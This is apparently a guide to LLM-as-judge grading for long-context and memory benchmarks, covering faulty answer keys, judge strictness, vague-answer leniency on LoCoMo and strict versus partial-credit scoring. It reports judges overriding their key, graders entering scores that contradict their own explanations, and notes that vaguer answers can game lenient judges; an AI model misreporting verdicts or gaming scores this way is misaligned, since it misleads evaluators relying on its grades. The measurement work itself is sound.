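| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |

Judges with similar accuracy can behave very differently. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answers, so it did no better than a program that rejects everything. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most of both kinds. With a faulty key, GPT-4o would lower scores and Qwen-3-4B-think would raise them.

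Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges are unreliable and that larger models are no more reliable than smaller ones. Most of their data support this, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Training a model to reason before it answers may also help. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version, although the 4B model hardly benefited.

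Random swaps are also harsher than most real errors in a key. A key that says Sunday instead of Saturday is closer to a plausible swap. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8.4 and 13.0 on the other datasets.

### Prior knowledge as the cause

Lee and colleagues found several signs that the judges' prior knowledge causes the accuracy gap. When they replaced the answer key with the judge's own wrong answer, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was larger when the replacement key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

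The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where its verdict was right at first but wrong when it was told to reason. In all 50, GPT-4o drew on outside knowledge. One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped key and the answer named Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the key was wrong, that the answer repeated the error and that the enemy should be Shere Khan, and then rejected the answer.

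The test with the judge's own answers is weaker evidence than it looks. On those questions the original key contradicts the judge, so a judge that always put its own knowledge first should have been less accurate with the original key than with the swapped one, but the two accuracies were nearly equal. A conflict between the key and the judge's own answer doesn't seem to be enough to make the judge ignore the key. The judge probably also has to be confident of its answer or find the key absurd.

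### What prompting did not fix

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's instructions. The table gives the accuracy gap on SciQ, where smaller is better.

| Instructions | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the key, even if it differs from your own knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
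| Reason several times and take the majority verdict | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Explicitly telling the judge to use only the key reduced the gap on all four datasets, though most of it remained. The instruction is easy to add, so it belongs in any grading prompt. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but hurt with random swaps on SciQ, apparently because it let the judge argue against the key. Two grading prompts from earlier research didn't remove the gap either. Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o made far more difference than any of these instructions.

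GPT-4o is an old model by now, but it still matters for published scores. *Learning What Not to Forget* used it as the judge, and many LoCoMo results come from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

### Tests built on invented facts

Every question in the swap experiment has a real answer that the judge may have learned in training. Questions about invented facts, such as those in Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's Balzac quizzes, have no real answer that could conflict with the key. The smaller gaps for obscure names and fast-changing facts suggest that judges follow the key better on such questions, so the problem is probably much smaller in these tests than the SciQ figures imply, though the experiment doesn't measure it directly.

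The answer key could still conflict with what the judge believes in three situations. Some testers change a well-known fact in the text to see whether the model reads it, which creates the same conflict that Lee and colleagues studied. An invented fact can also be so strange that the judge rejects it as false. And a test on real documents may ask for a figure that a company later revised, when the judge has learned the newer one.

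Letting the judge overrule the answer key rarely helps in a long-context test, though it sometimes produces the right verdict when the key is wrong. The judge hasn't read the text, so it has no good grounds for overruling the key. A tester can also correct a wrong entry and grade again, but can't easily fix a judge that follows only some entries.

### A judge that can't answer the question needs a correct key

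*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge depends on its answer key. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of those 40 reference answers and rewrote those 15.

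Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models also served as judges without a key, with their own answer as the key, and with a key written by people. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in nearly the same way as Scott's π and has the same scale.

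| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No key | Own answer as key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human key, the judges were close to useless on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With a human key, even the small Qwen model agreed with people better than GPT-4o did without one. The "No" rows nearly always apply to long-context tests, because the judge never sees the text and so can't answer the questions itself.

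Whether the key is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average κ over the five judges was 0.69 with human keys and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.50 with a key from an unrelated question, 0.46 with no key and only 0.21 with a key that people had altered to be subtly wrong.

The κ of 0.21 also shows that the judges followed the wrong key only partly. A judge that followed it completely would reject almost every answer and have a κ near 0, while one that ignored it should reach about 0.46. Most departures from the wrong key were mistakes, such as marking an answer as matching the key when it didn't, but in some cases the judge identified the key's error and overruled it.

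Krumdick and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, people verify every reference answer. A tester can save time by having a model draft the key, as long as a person then checks each entry against the text.

### Auditing the key

A tester can take the first two of these steps before running any model on the test, and the other three after the first full run.

1. **Store the evidence with each entry.** Record the passage that supports the answer, any acceptable alternatives and the details an answer must contain. Check that every detail appears in the text the model will receive. This alone would have caught the Ferrari.
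2. **Answer the questions from the evidence alone.** Give a strong model, or a second person, the question and the supporting passages but not the key, and read every case where the answer differs from the entry. The *LazyMem* team ran LoCoMo in this way for another purpose, and the judge accepted only 75% of the answers. A tester would thus have to read about a quarter of the questions, and most of those would turn out to have a sound key.
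3. **Look for patterns after the first full run.** Read the questions that every model fails, those on which weak models beat strong ones, and those on which several models agree on an answer that isn't in the key.
4. **Check a random sample of the rest.** The suspicious questions can't show how common errors are in the whole key. If 100 random entries contain 6 errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 12%. If 150 contain none, it is probably below 2%.
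5. **Correct the key and grade every model again.** The people who decide on a correction shouldn't know which system it helps. Give the new key a version number, so that nobody compares scores from different versions.

*Mnemosyne* rechecked only the rejected answers of its own system, so any errors it found could only raise that system's score. *LazyMem* used a much fairer method, in which annotators checked every acceptance and rejection for every system in the comparison.

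### Running a small swap test

Testing whether a judge follows the key takes an afternoon and a few hundred judge calls:

1. Pick about 100 questions from the test, including those with the strangest facts and any that contradict common knowledge.
2. Write a wrong reference answer for each one. Make half of them plausible and take the other half from unrelated questions. For the vineyard, a plausible one would be "to pay for her daughter's wedding".
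3. Write one full-sentence answer that matches the original reference and one that matches the wrong one.
4. Grade all four pairings with exactly the prompt, model and settings of the real test. For 100 questions this makes 400 verdicts.
5. Calculate the share of right verdicts for each pairing separately, because a single average would hide the difference between a judge that rejects everything and one that accepts everything.

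With 100 questions, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, which is precise enough to tell a judge like GPT-5 from one like GPT-4o. If a judge gets less than about 90% right in either pairing with a swapped key, the tester should read its mistakes, add the instruction to use only the key and run the test again. If that doesn't help, the tester should try another judge. If the judge also fails with the original keys, the problem is more basic, such as a confusing prompt or a program that misreads the verdicts.

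## Deciding how strict the judge should be

Strictness is how closely an answer must match the key for the judge to accept it. A stricter judge makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Even a perfect answer key doesn't settle every case, such as whether "to pay off debts" is close enough in the example of Madame Vidal's vineyard. If the tester doesn't write a rule for such answers, the judge applies its own, and different models apply very different ones.

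### Cases that need a rule

Most disputed answers belong to one of a few types. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Case | Key | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detail | To pay her son's gambling debts | To pay her son's gambling debts, after two bad harvests |
| Missing detail | To pay her son's gambling debts | To pay off debts |
| Hedging | To pay her son's gambling debts | Probably to pay her son's gambling debts |
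| Conflicting answers | To pay her son's gambling debts | To pay her son's gambling debts, or for her daughter's dowry |
| Rounding | 41,850 francs | About 42,000 francs |
| Date | 3 May 1821 | In May 1821 |
| Incomplete list | Lucien, Armand and Colette | Lucien and Armand |

A judge without the novel can't check extra details in an answer, such as whether there were any bad harvests. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Islamic law, has its graders identify the core elements of the reference answer and ignore minor errors outside them. This is usually the better rule for long-context tests too, because a novel contains far more than a one-line key, so many added details will be true. However, it also lets a model invent details without losing points.

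When an answer omits a detail, the verdict should depend on whether the key marks that detail as required. Some judges also give credit to answers that discuss the right passage without answering the question. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek school exams, a model had to identify which word in an ancient text a pronoun refers to. The model named the wrong word but explained the passage around it, and the judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave it partial credit for the explanation.

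A hedge such as "probably" changes how confident an answer sounds but not the answer itself. Unless the test measures confidence, a hedged answer that commits to one reason should pass. Judges may need to be told this. *TARAZ* (2026), a paper on a Persian short-answer test, cites the EMBER benchmark as evidence that LLM judges mark down correct answers that express uncertainty. Prompts that forbid guessing probably make models hedge more, so a judge that marks down hedging would penalize models for following the prompt.

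An answer that offers two reasons without choosing between them shouldn't pass, or models could improve their scores by listing every plausible reason. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a more generous rule. Its GPT-4o judge, whose prompt was designed for wordy answers, had to consider the whole answer and mark it correct if any part contained the right information. Two of the researchers graded 235 answers by the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 90.2% and 86.0% of them. This is evidence that the judge applied the rule much as people would, but not that the rule was a good one.

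The answer key should state the tolerance for numbers and dates. "About 42,000 francs" is within half a percent of the right price, which is close enough if the question is roughly what the vineyard sold for. Gadzhiev and Kislov say their memory system's remaining errors on questions about time were near misses, such as giving a month instead of an exact date. Their judge rejected those answers, but another reasonable rule would have accepted them.

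When the answer is a list, the judge needs a rule for wrong additions as well as omissions. If only omissions count against the answer, a model asked to list certain characters in a novel can pass by naming all of them.

### One answer under two instructions

Suppose a model gives this answer to the question about the vineyard: "She probably sold it because the family was in debt, and then she moved to Lyon." Here are two instructions that a tester might write:

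- Generous: "Mark the answer correct if it gives the main point of the reference answer. Allow for different wording, missing details and extra information."
- Strict: "Mark the answer correct only if it states everything in the reference answer and adds nothing. If in doubt, mark it wrong."

| Part of the answer | Generous instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | No effect | May count as doubt |
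| "The family" instead of "her son" | Acceptable | Missing detail |
| No mention of gambling | Acceptable | Missing detail |
| The move to Lyon | No effect | Added information |
| Verdict | 1 | 0 |

Both verdicts follow from their instructions, but neither instruction is based on the purpose of the question. If the aim is to test whether the model read the passage about the son, "the family was in debt" is weak evidence. Debt is a common reason for selling land in a nineteenth-century novel, so a model could guess it.

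A more specific instruction, strict only about the fact that the question tests, would work better: "The answer must say that she needed the money for her son's debts. It need not mention gambling. Ignore hedging if the answer commits to one reason, and ignore additions that don't contradict the reference answer." The answer above still fails, because it doesn't say whose debts they were. But "she had to settle what her son owed" now passes, while a judge that took the earlier strict instruction literally would reject it for leaving out the gambling.

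### Instructions in published tests

Mem0, which sells a memory system for AI agents, instructs its judge to "be generous with grading", according to Gadzhiev and Kislov, who work on a competing product.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LongMemEval*, gave their judge, GPT-4o, separate instructions for different types of questions.

| Type of question | Rule for the judge |
|---|---|
| Most questions | Accept an answer that contains the correct answer, is equivalent to it or contains all the intermediate steps. Reject one with only part of the required information. |
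| Time | The same, but accept a number of days, weeks or months that is off by one. |
| Facts that changed | Accept old information next to the new, as long as the updated answer is the required one. |
| Personal preferences | Accept an answer that uses the user's personal information correctly, even if it doesn't cover every point in the key. |

Most of these exceptions have a good reason. Two people who count the days between two dates can differ by one, depending on whether they include the first day. If a user went to Hawaii last month and to Paris last week, "Paris, and Hawaii before that" is a good answer to the question "Where was my most recent trip?"

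Two of the rules are looser than they look. One question asks how many months ago the user last visited a museum with a friend, and the answer is 5. If the tolerance covers months, 4 and 6 also pass, although each is off by 20%. Another question asks how many hours the user works in a typical week in peak season. The chats mention an average of 40 hours and another 10 in peak season, so the answer is 50. A model that reports both numbers without adding them has arguably given all the intermediate steps. Passing that response may be fine if the question tests retrieval, but it is too generous if the question also tests whether the model can combine facts.

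Wu and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 60 answers of each type. The judge and the experts agreed on all 60 answers about changed facts and on 59 about time, but on only 56 about preferences, where the rule leaves the most to the judge's discretion. The samples are too small to draw firm conclusions from the difference.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili went to the other extreme and graded their Balzac quizzes by a single strict rule. When they checked 60 answers, the judge and a person disagreed on only one. They say disputes typically involve a long, partly correct answer to a question that requires a conclusion, where the judge gave a 0 and a person might have wanted to give some credit. The rule is easy to apply to an invented fact with a short answer, but harder with an explanation.

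### Vague wrong answers on LoCoMo

Penfield Labs, the company that found the errors in LoCoMo's answer key, also tested how lenient the LoCoMo judge is. It generated a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions that stayed on the right topic but missed every specific detail. It then graded these answers with GPT-4o-mini, using the settings and prompts of published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It was much better at catching specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, and rejected about 89% of answers that contained them.

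A judge that accepts vague answers on the right topic rewards weak retrieval. When a memory system finds the right conversation but misses the sentence with the answer, the model has only the topic to work from. Asked what pets Melanie has, it may reply that she has several animals she is very fond of. The judge is likely to accept this, while a system that gives the specific answer "two cats and a parrot" will probably lose the point.

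The next table shows how much this could matter for three invented systems if the judge accepts every correct answer, 62.81% of vague answers and 11% of answers with a specific error.

| System | Questions it answers correctly | What it does on the rest | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Gives a vague answer | 85.1% |
| B | 60% | Gives a wrong detail | 64.4% |
| C | 80% | Gives a wrong detail | 82.2% |

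System A scores higher than system C although it answers far fewer questions correctly. A developer who tunes a system to raise this score will find that vaguer answers help.

A system that gave only vague answers on the right topic would score about 63%. Gadzhiev and Kislov list published LoCoMo scores of 58.1% for the memory system LangMem and 52.9% for ChatGPT's memory. Those scores come from different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a score of 60% may mean little under a lenient judge.

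Penfield Labs goes too far, however, when it says that score differences below 63% are not interpretable. That figure is the judge's error rate on vague, wrong answers, so its effect on scores depends on how often real systems give such answers. If they make up 5% of a system's answers, its score rises by about 3 points. If two systems are equally vague, much of the effect cancels out in the comparison. A tester can find out how common vague answers are by reading a hundred or so accepted answers. A simple remedy is to instruct the judge, in its prompt, to reject any answer that gives the topic without the detail asked for.

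### A strict preamble that stopped models from grading

Strict wording can do even more damage, at least on a different kind of test. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam in which 570 students wrote programs for up to 35 points. Two people graded each exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Language models then graded the same programs, with a reference solution and a list of points for each part. In the figures below, error is the average distance between a model's total and the mean of the two human totals. Habibullah and colleagues count an error of 8 points or more as outside the usable range.

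The default prompt described the grader as a strict but fair teaching assistant. With this prompt, all 17 open models stayed in the usable range, with errors from 2.85 to 7.49. The researchers then replaced that description with three sentences that described the grader as a harsh teaching assistant and told it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work and never to give partial credit for a task that doesn't run correctly. This pushed 14 of the 17 models out of the usable range. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave practically every student zero.

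The next experiment separated the tone from the two sentences that withhold credit. The table gives the error in points.

| Preamble | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict but fair (default) | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| Harsh, with no further rule | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| Harsh, minimum defensible score | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| Harsh, no partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
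| Harsh, both rules | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The word "harsh" added about two points of error or less. The rules caused most of the added error, though which rule mattered more depended on the model. When the researchers kept both rules but called the assistant fair, Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.05. Two other preambles included instructions to grade rigorously or exactingly but left out these rules, and each pushed only two of 13 open models out of range.

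Some models entered scores that contradicted their own explanations. Both human graders gave one student full marks on a 12-point question, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed 10 points of credit in its explanation and then entered a score of 0. Of the submissions it scored zero on that question, 20% had an explanation that awarded points. The share was 43% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A tester whose judge writes explanations should therefore compare a sample of them with the scores.

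The cause of the errors is still unclear. The preamble forbids the partial credit that the list of points requires, but this conflict may not explain them, because when the researchers removed the breakdown into points, the errors under the strict preamble grew for all five models they tried. Splitting the work into one call per item on the list brought only one of four models back into range. The easy solution is to leave out the two sentences. Fine-tuning on about 3,900 human-graded examples also left five small models almost unaffected by strict wording.

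The leading closed models still distinguished good work from bad, but they gave lower marks. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. GPT-5.5's average mark fell by 2.6 points out of 35, a drop larger than many published differences between models.

#### Why seven models improved on a second exam

Habibullah and colleagues repeated the experiment on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students and about 65 points. This time the strict preamble made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better.

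The strict preamble helped on this exam because its bias toward low marks partly offset an existing bias toward high ones. With the default prompt, 15 of the 17 models gave too many points. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, gave 9.52 points too many on average. On the first exam, no model had given more than 1.68 points too many, so lowering the marks mostly added to the error.

Strictness tuned on one test may therefore be wrong for the next, and so may lenient wording. On the second exam, a lenient preamble made scores from Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap closed model, 17.80 points too high, which pushed the model out of the usable range.

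#### How far this applies to binary grading

In both exams, code earns points part by part, whereas a long-context judge usually chooses between 0 and 1. A ban on partial credit conflicts with part-by-part scoring but fits a binary scale. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used such a ban with GPT-5-mini, and it still graded normally. So the figure of 14 out of 17 can't predict how many models would fail as binary judges. Most of the open models also date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small.

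A general instruction to withhold credit may still make a judge reject almost everything, especially if the judge is a small open model. A quick way to check is to have the judge grade the reference answers. It should accept nearly all of them, and if it rejects many, there is a problem with its instructions.

### Sixty judge designs on the same answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested binary grading directly in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Ten models then judged the answers, given the question and the reference answer. Each judge used every combination of three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs.

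On average, the judges were right 96.5% of the time, and even the worst design reached 92.7%. Reasoning effort made hardly any difference. But the kind of mistake the judges made varied with the prompt. Leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, was 28.9 percentage points lower with the most detailed prompt than with the shortest.

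Leniency is easy to misread because it falls both when false acceptances become rarer and when false rejections become more common. The study's totals and percentages are enough to calculate both counts. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Errors | False acceptances | False rejections | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| With some instructions and four examples | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
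| Detailed | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The detailed prompt cut false acceptances by about a quarter but tripled false rejections, so the judges made more mistakes overall. The average score still became more accurate, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out under the detailed prompt. The judges overstated Gemini's score by about 2.1 points with the short prompt and by 0.2 with the detailed one.

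The averages hide large differences between judges. The next table gives the number of errors in 1,200 verdicts for five of them.

| Judge | False acceptances, short prompt | False acceptances, detailed prompt | False rejections, short prompt | False rejections, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
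| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro became much less lenient by the study's definition, but only because they rejected more correct answers. They accepted at least as many wrong answers as before. Claude Sonnet 5 made slightly fewer errors of both kinds.

The detailed prompt also had stricter rules, so its length may not be the cause. Under those rules, the judge had to check the reasoning behind a correct final value and reject the whole answer for one critical error or one missing part. A judge that follows them will reject some answers whose final value matches the key. Nobody tested an equally detailed prompt with generous rules, and such a prompt might well have had the opposite effect.

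Changing the judge model mattered even more than changing the prompt. Across all prompts, leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a difference of 56.1 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash overstated the test score by about 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by about 0.8, so the same 600 answers would get scores more than six points apart. Gemini 3.7 Flash was grading answers from another Google model, which may have contributed to its leniency. A tester in that position should have a judge from another company regrade the answers.

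The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the designs agreed and their verdict became the correct label, so a mistake that nearly all judges shared would count as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff labeled the other 47 by hand, and on those the judges were right only 64.4% of the time. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of those 47.

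These 47 answers are the best guide to the disputed cases in a long-context test. Such cases are likely to be more common there because fewer of the questions have a short, definite answer, which is also a reason to be careful with the study's advice to prefer minimal prompts. A short prompt is fine when the answer key is a number, but it leaves the grading rule to the judge when the key is a reason, and the score then depends on which model the tester chose.

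### Choosing strictness by the cost of each error

A tester can compare two instructions by giving each kind of error a cost:

total cost = cost of a false acceptance × number of false acceptances + cost of a false rejection × number of false rejections

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, switching from the short prompt to the detailed one avoids 81 false acceptances but adds 150 false rejections. The switch is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 1.85 (150 / 81) times as bad as a false rejection. For gpt-oss 120b, this threshold is 1.33. For GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the detailed prompt is never worthwhile because it avoids no false acceptances. For Claude Sonnet 5, the detailed prompt is better however the two errors are weighted.

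Whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm depends on how the score will be used. A hospital choosing a model to read patient records has more to lose from a false acceptance, since it might buy a model that misses drug allergies. A researcher who wants to show that models overlook facts in the middle of a long text should worry more about false rejections, because every correct answer the judge rejects looks like an overlooked fact. A good rule of thumb is to choose the strictness that makes one's own conclusion harder to reach. Developers who advertise a memory system should therefore grade it strictly, and critics who say such systems fail should grade them generously.

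If the purpose is only to compare models, neither error is worse in itself, and the judge just needs to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as it can. When the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the reported gap between two models is, on average, the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the invented judge at the start, the factor is 0.85. The best instruction is therefore the one that gives the judge the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity won't be the same for every model if one answers vaguely and another doesn't, as the LoCoMo example shows, so the tester should deal with vague answers first.

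Choosing between two instructions takes less human grading than one might expect. Wherever they lead to the same verdict, they make the same mistakes, so a person only has to grade the answers on which they differ. In the study of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, about 3% of the verdicts changed between the short and the detailed prompt. On a test with 5,000 answers, that would be about 155 answers to read. A practical procedure is:

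1. Sort the questions by the kind of answer they need, and write a rule for each disputed case that can occur.
2. Write a generous and a strict version of the instruction, and grade all the answers with both.
3. Have a person with access to the text grade the answers on which the two versions differ, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Count the false acceptances and false rejections that each version adds, and apply the costs.
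5. Write about 50 vague answers on the right topic and 50 with one wrong detail, and check that the chosen version rejects nearly all of them.
6. Fix the instruction before looking at the ranking of the models. If the other version would change the ranking, publish both results.

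## Scoring all-or-nothing or with partial credit

When a question has one short answer, such as a date, the judge's verdict is the score, but many long-context questions have several parts. Suppose a question asks when Madame Vidal sold her vineyard, to whom, for how much, why, and where she went afterwards, and a model gets everything right except the price. Its answer would score zero on Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's Balzac quizzes and most of a point on other tests.

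The scoring rule can change a score more than the choice of model does. *CL-bench Life* (2026) presents a test built on chat histories, personal notes and activity logs. GPT-5.4 passes 19% of the tasks if an answer must meet every criterion, and about 77% if meeting 60% of the criteria is enough. Under the strict rule, all ten models tested score between 6% and 19%.

### The rules as formulas

Most scoring rules start from a list of k criteria for each question. Let zᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion i, and 0 if it doesn't.

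| Rule | Score for one question | Vineyard answer with the wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 1 or 0, as the judge decides | Depends on the instructions |
| All criteria required | z₁ × z₂ × … × zₖ | 0 |
| Share of criteria met | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / k | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Weighted share | (w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) | 6/7 = 0.86 |

In the last row, the reason for the sale has a weight of 3 and every other part a weight of 1. *MathVis* (2026), a test of mathematical drawing, uses this formula and also allows verdicts between 0 and 1.

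The first two rules are both all-or-nothing. The judge decides what counts as a complete answer when it gives a single verdict, but when it grades against a list of criteria, the person who wrote the list decides, and a program multiplies the verdicts. Leaving the multiplication to the program is safer, because some graders rejected almost everything when told never to give partial credit.

A tester who reports the share of criteria met can calculate it for each question and average the results, or pool all the criteria in the test. Pooling gives more weight to questions with more criteria. Tasks in *CL-bench Life* have between 2 and 40 criteria, so with pooling, a task with 40 would count twenty times as much as a task with 2.

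None of these formulas distinguishes a wrong price from a missing one. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, do so in their test GAMUT, which has the judge mark each criterion as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of these verdicts, the score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that leaves out the price scores 4/5, or 0.80, while one that gets the price wrong scores (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.33. GAMUT calculates this score separately for essential, valuable and background facts, then combines the three scores with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fixed weights prevent a long list of minor facts from outweighing the few that matter.

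### Why strict scores are so low

Suppose a model gets each of an answer's k parts right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k parts are right is pᵏ, but the expected share of parts right is still p.

| Chance that each part is right | All 5 parts right | All 15 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

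A strict score therefore depends heavily on how many parts the questions have. It also exaggerates differences between good models. On 15-part questions, a model that gets 95% of the parts right scores more than twice as high as one that gets 90% right.

Real errors usually cluster, because a model that misses the right chapter gets several parts wrong. A model might find the right chapter for 84% of the questions, get each of five parts right 95% of the time on those, and get nothing right on the rest. Its average share is 80%, as in the first row, but its strict score is 0.84 × 0.77, or 65% instead of 33%. In the extreme case, where every answer is completely right or completely wrong, the strict score equals the average share.

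The results of *CL-bench Life* show this clustering. Its tasks have 13.2 criteria on average. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would need to meet about 88% of the criteria to get its strict score of 19%, and practically all its answers would meet at least 60% of them. Only about 77% of its answers do. So nearly a quarter of its answers are far from correct, while many others fail on only a few criteria.

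### Strict and partial scores for the same answers

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, the predecessor of *CL-bench Life*, to test whether models can learn new material from a text and apply it, such as the laws of an invented country or manuals for invented products. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks, with an average of 16.6 criteria per task and a maximum of 114. To solve a task, an answer must meet all of its criteria. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%.

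A low all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close the failures were. In *ContextGuard*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the criteria missed by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 9.6% of the CL-bench tasks according to their own judge. Of the tasks it failed, 48.3% missed at most three criteria and 72.6% at most five. Including the tasks it solved, the model missed at most three criteria on more than half of all tasks. Three misses is a lot for tasks with short lists of criteria, but the average list has almost 17, so most of the failures with at most three misses were probably near misses.

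*MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores. In its 102 tasks, models must learn a rule or procedure from manuals, images or videos and apply it to a new case.

| Model | All criteria met (%) | Share of criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 thinking | 26.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-6-Plus Thinking | 20.6 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 thinking | 19.6 | 66.0 |
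| Kimi-K2.5 Thinking | 16.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 15.7 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.7 | 59.9 |

The two rankings are almost the same except for Gemini, which ties with Qwen on criteria but solves fewer tasks (16 against 21). Gemini may spread its mistakes over more tasks, but a gap this small could easily be chance.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires answers with many more parts. For each of its 200 questions, an AI agent must search the web and fill in a table, which holds about 900 facts on average for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. One table lists every concert on Taylor Swift's tours over fifteen years and has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each cell right would complete this table without a mistake only 7% of the time.

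The next table compares the strict score with F1 for whole rows and for single cells. F1 penalizes wrong additions as well as omissions. Each AI entry is a team of agents running on one model.

| System | Perfect tables (%) | Row F1 (%) | Cell F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 |
| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

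These models are old by now, but their scores still show that the scoring method can change the ranking. Of the three systems, o3 has the highest score by perfect tables and the lowest by cells. Each system made 800 attempts, and o3 produced about 41 perfect tables to Claude's 29, which is weak evidence that o3 is better on the strict measure. The human score of 20% comes from only 20 questions, each answered by one person. It mainly shows that a careful person with unlimited time usually makes at least one mistake in a table this large.

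### Errors by the judge compound too

Under the all-criteria rule, a perfect answer fails if the judge wrongly rejects even one criterion. If the judge wrongly rejects a share r of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer with k criteria passes with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. For r = 2% and k = 15, this is 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74, so the judge fails about 26% of perfect answers. To keep that failure rate below 5%, the judge could wrongly reject at most about one in 290 met criteria.

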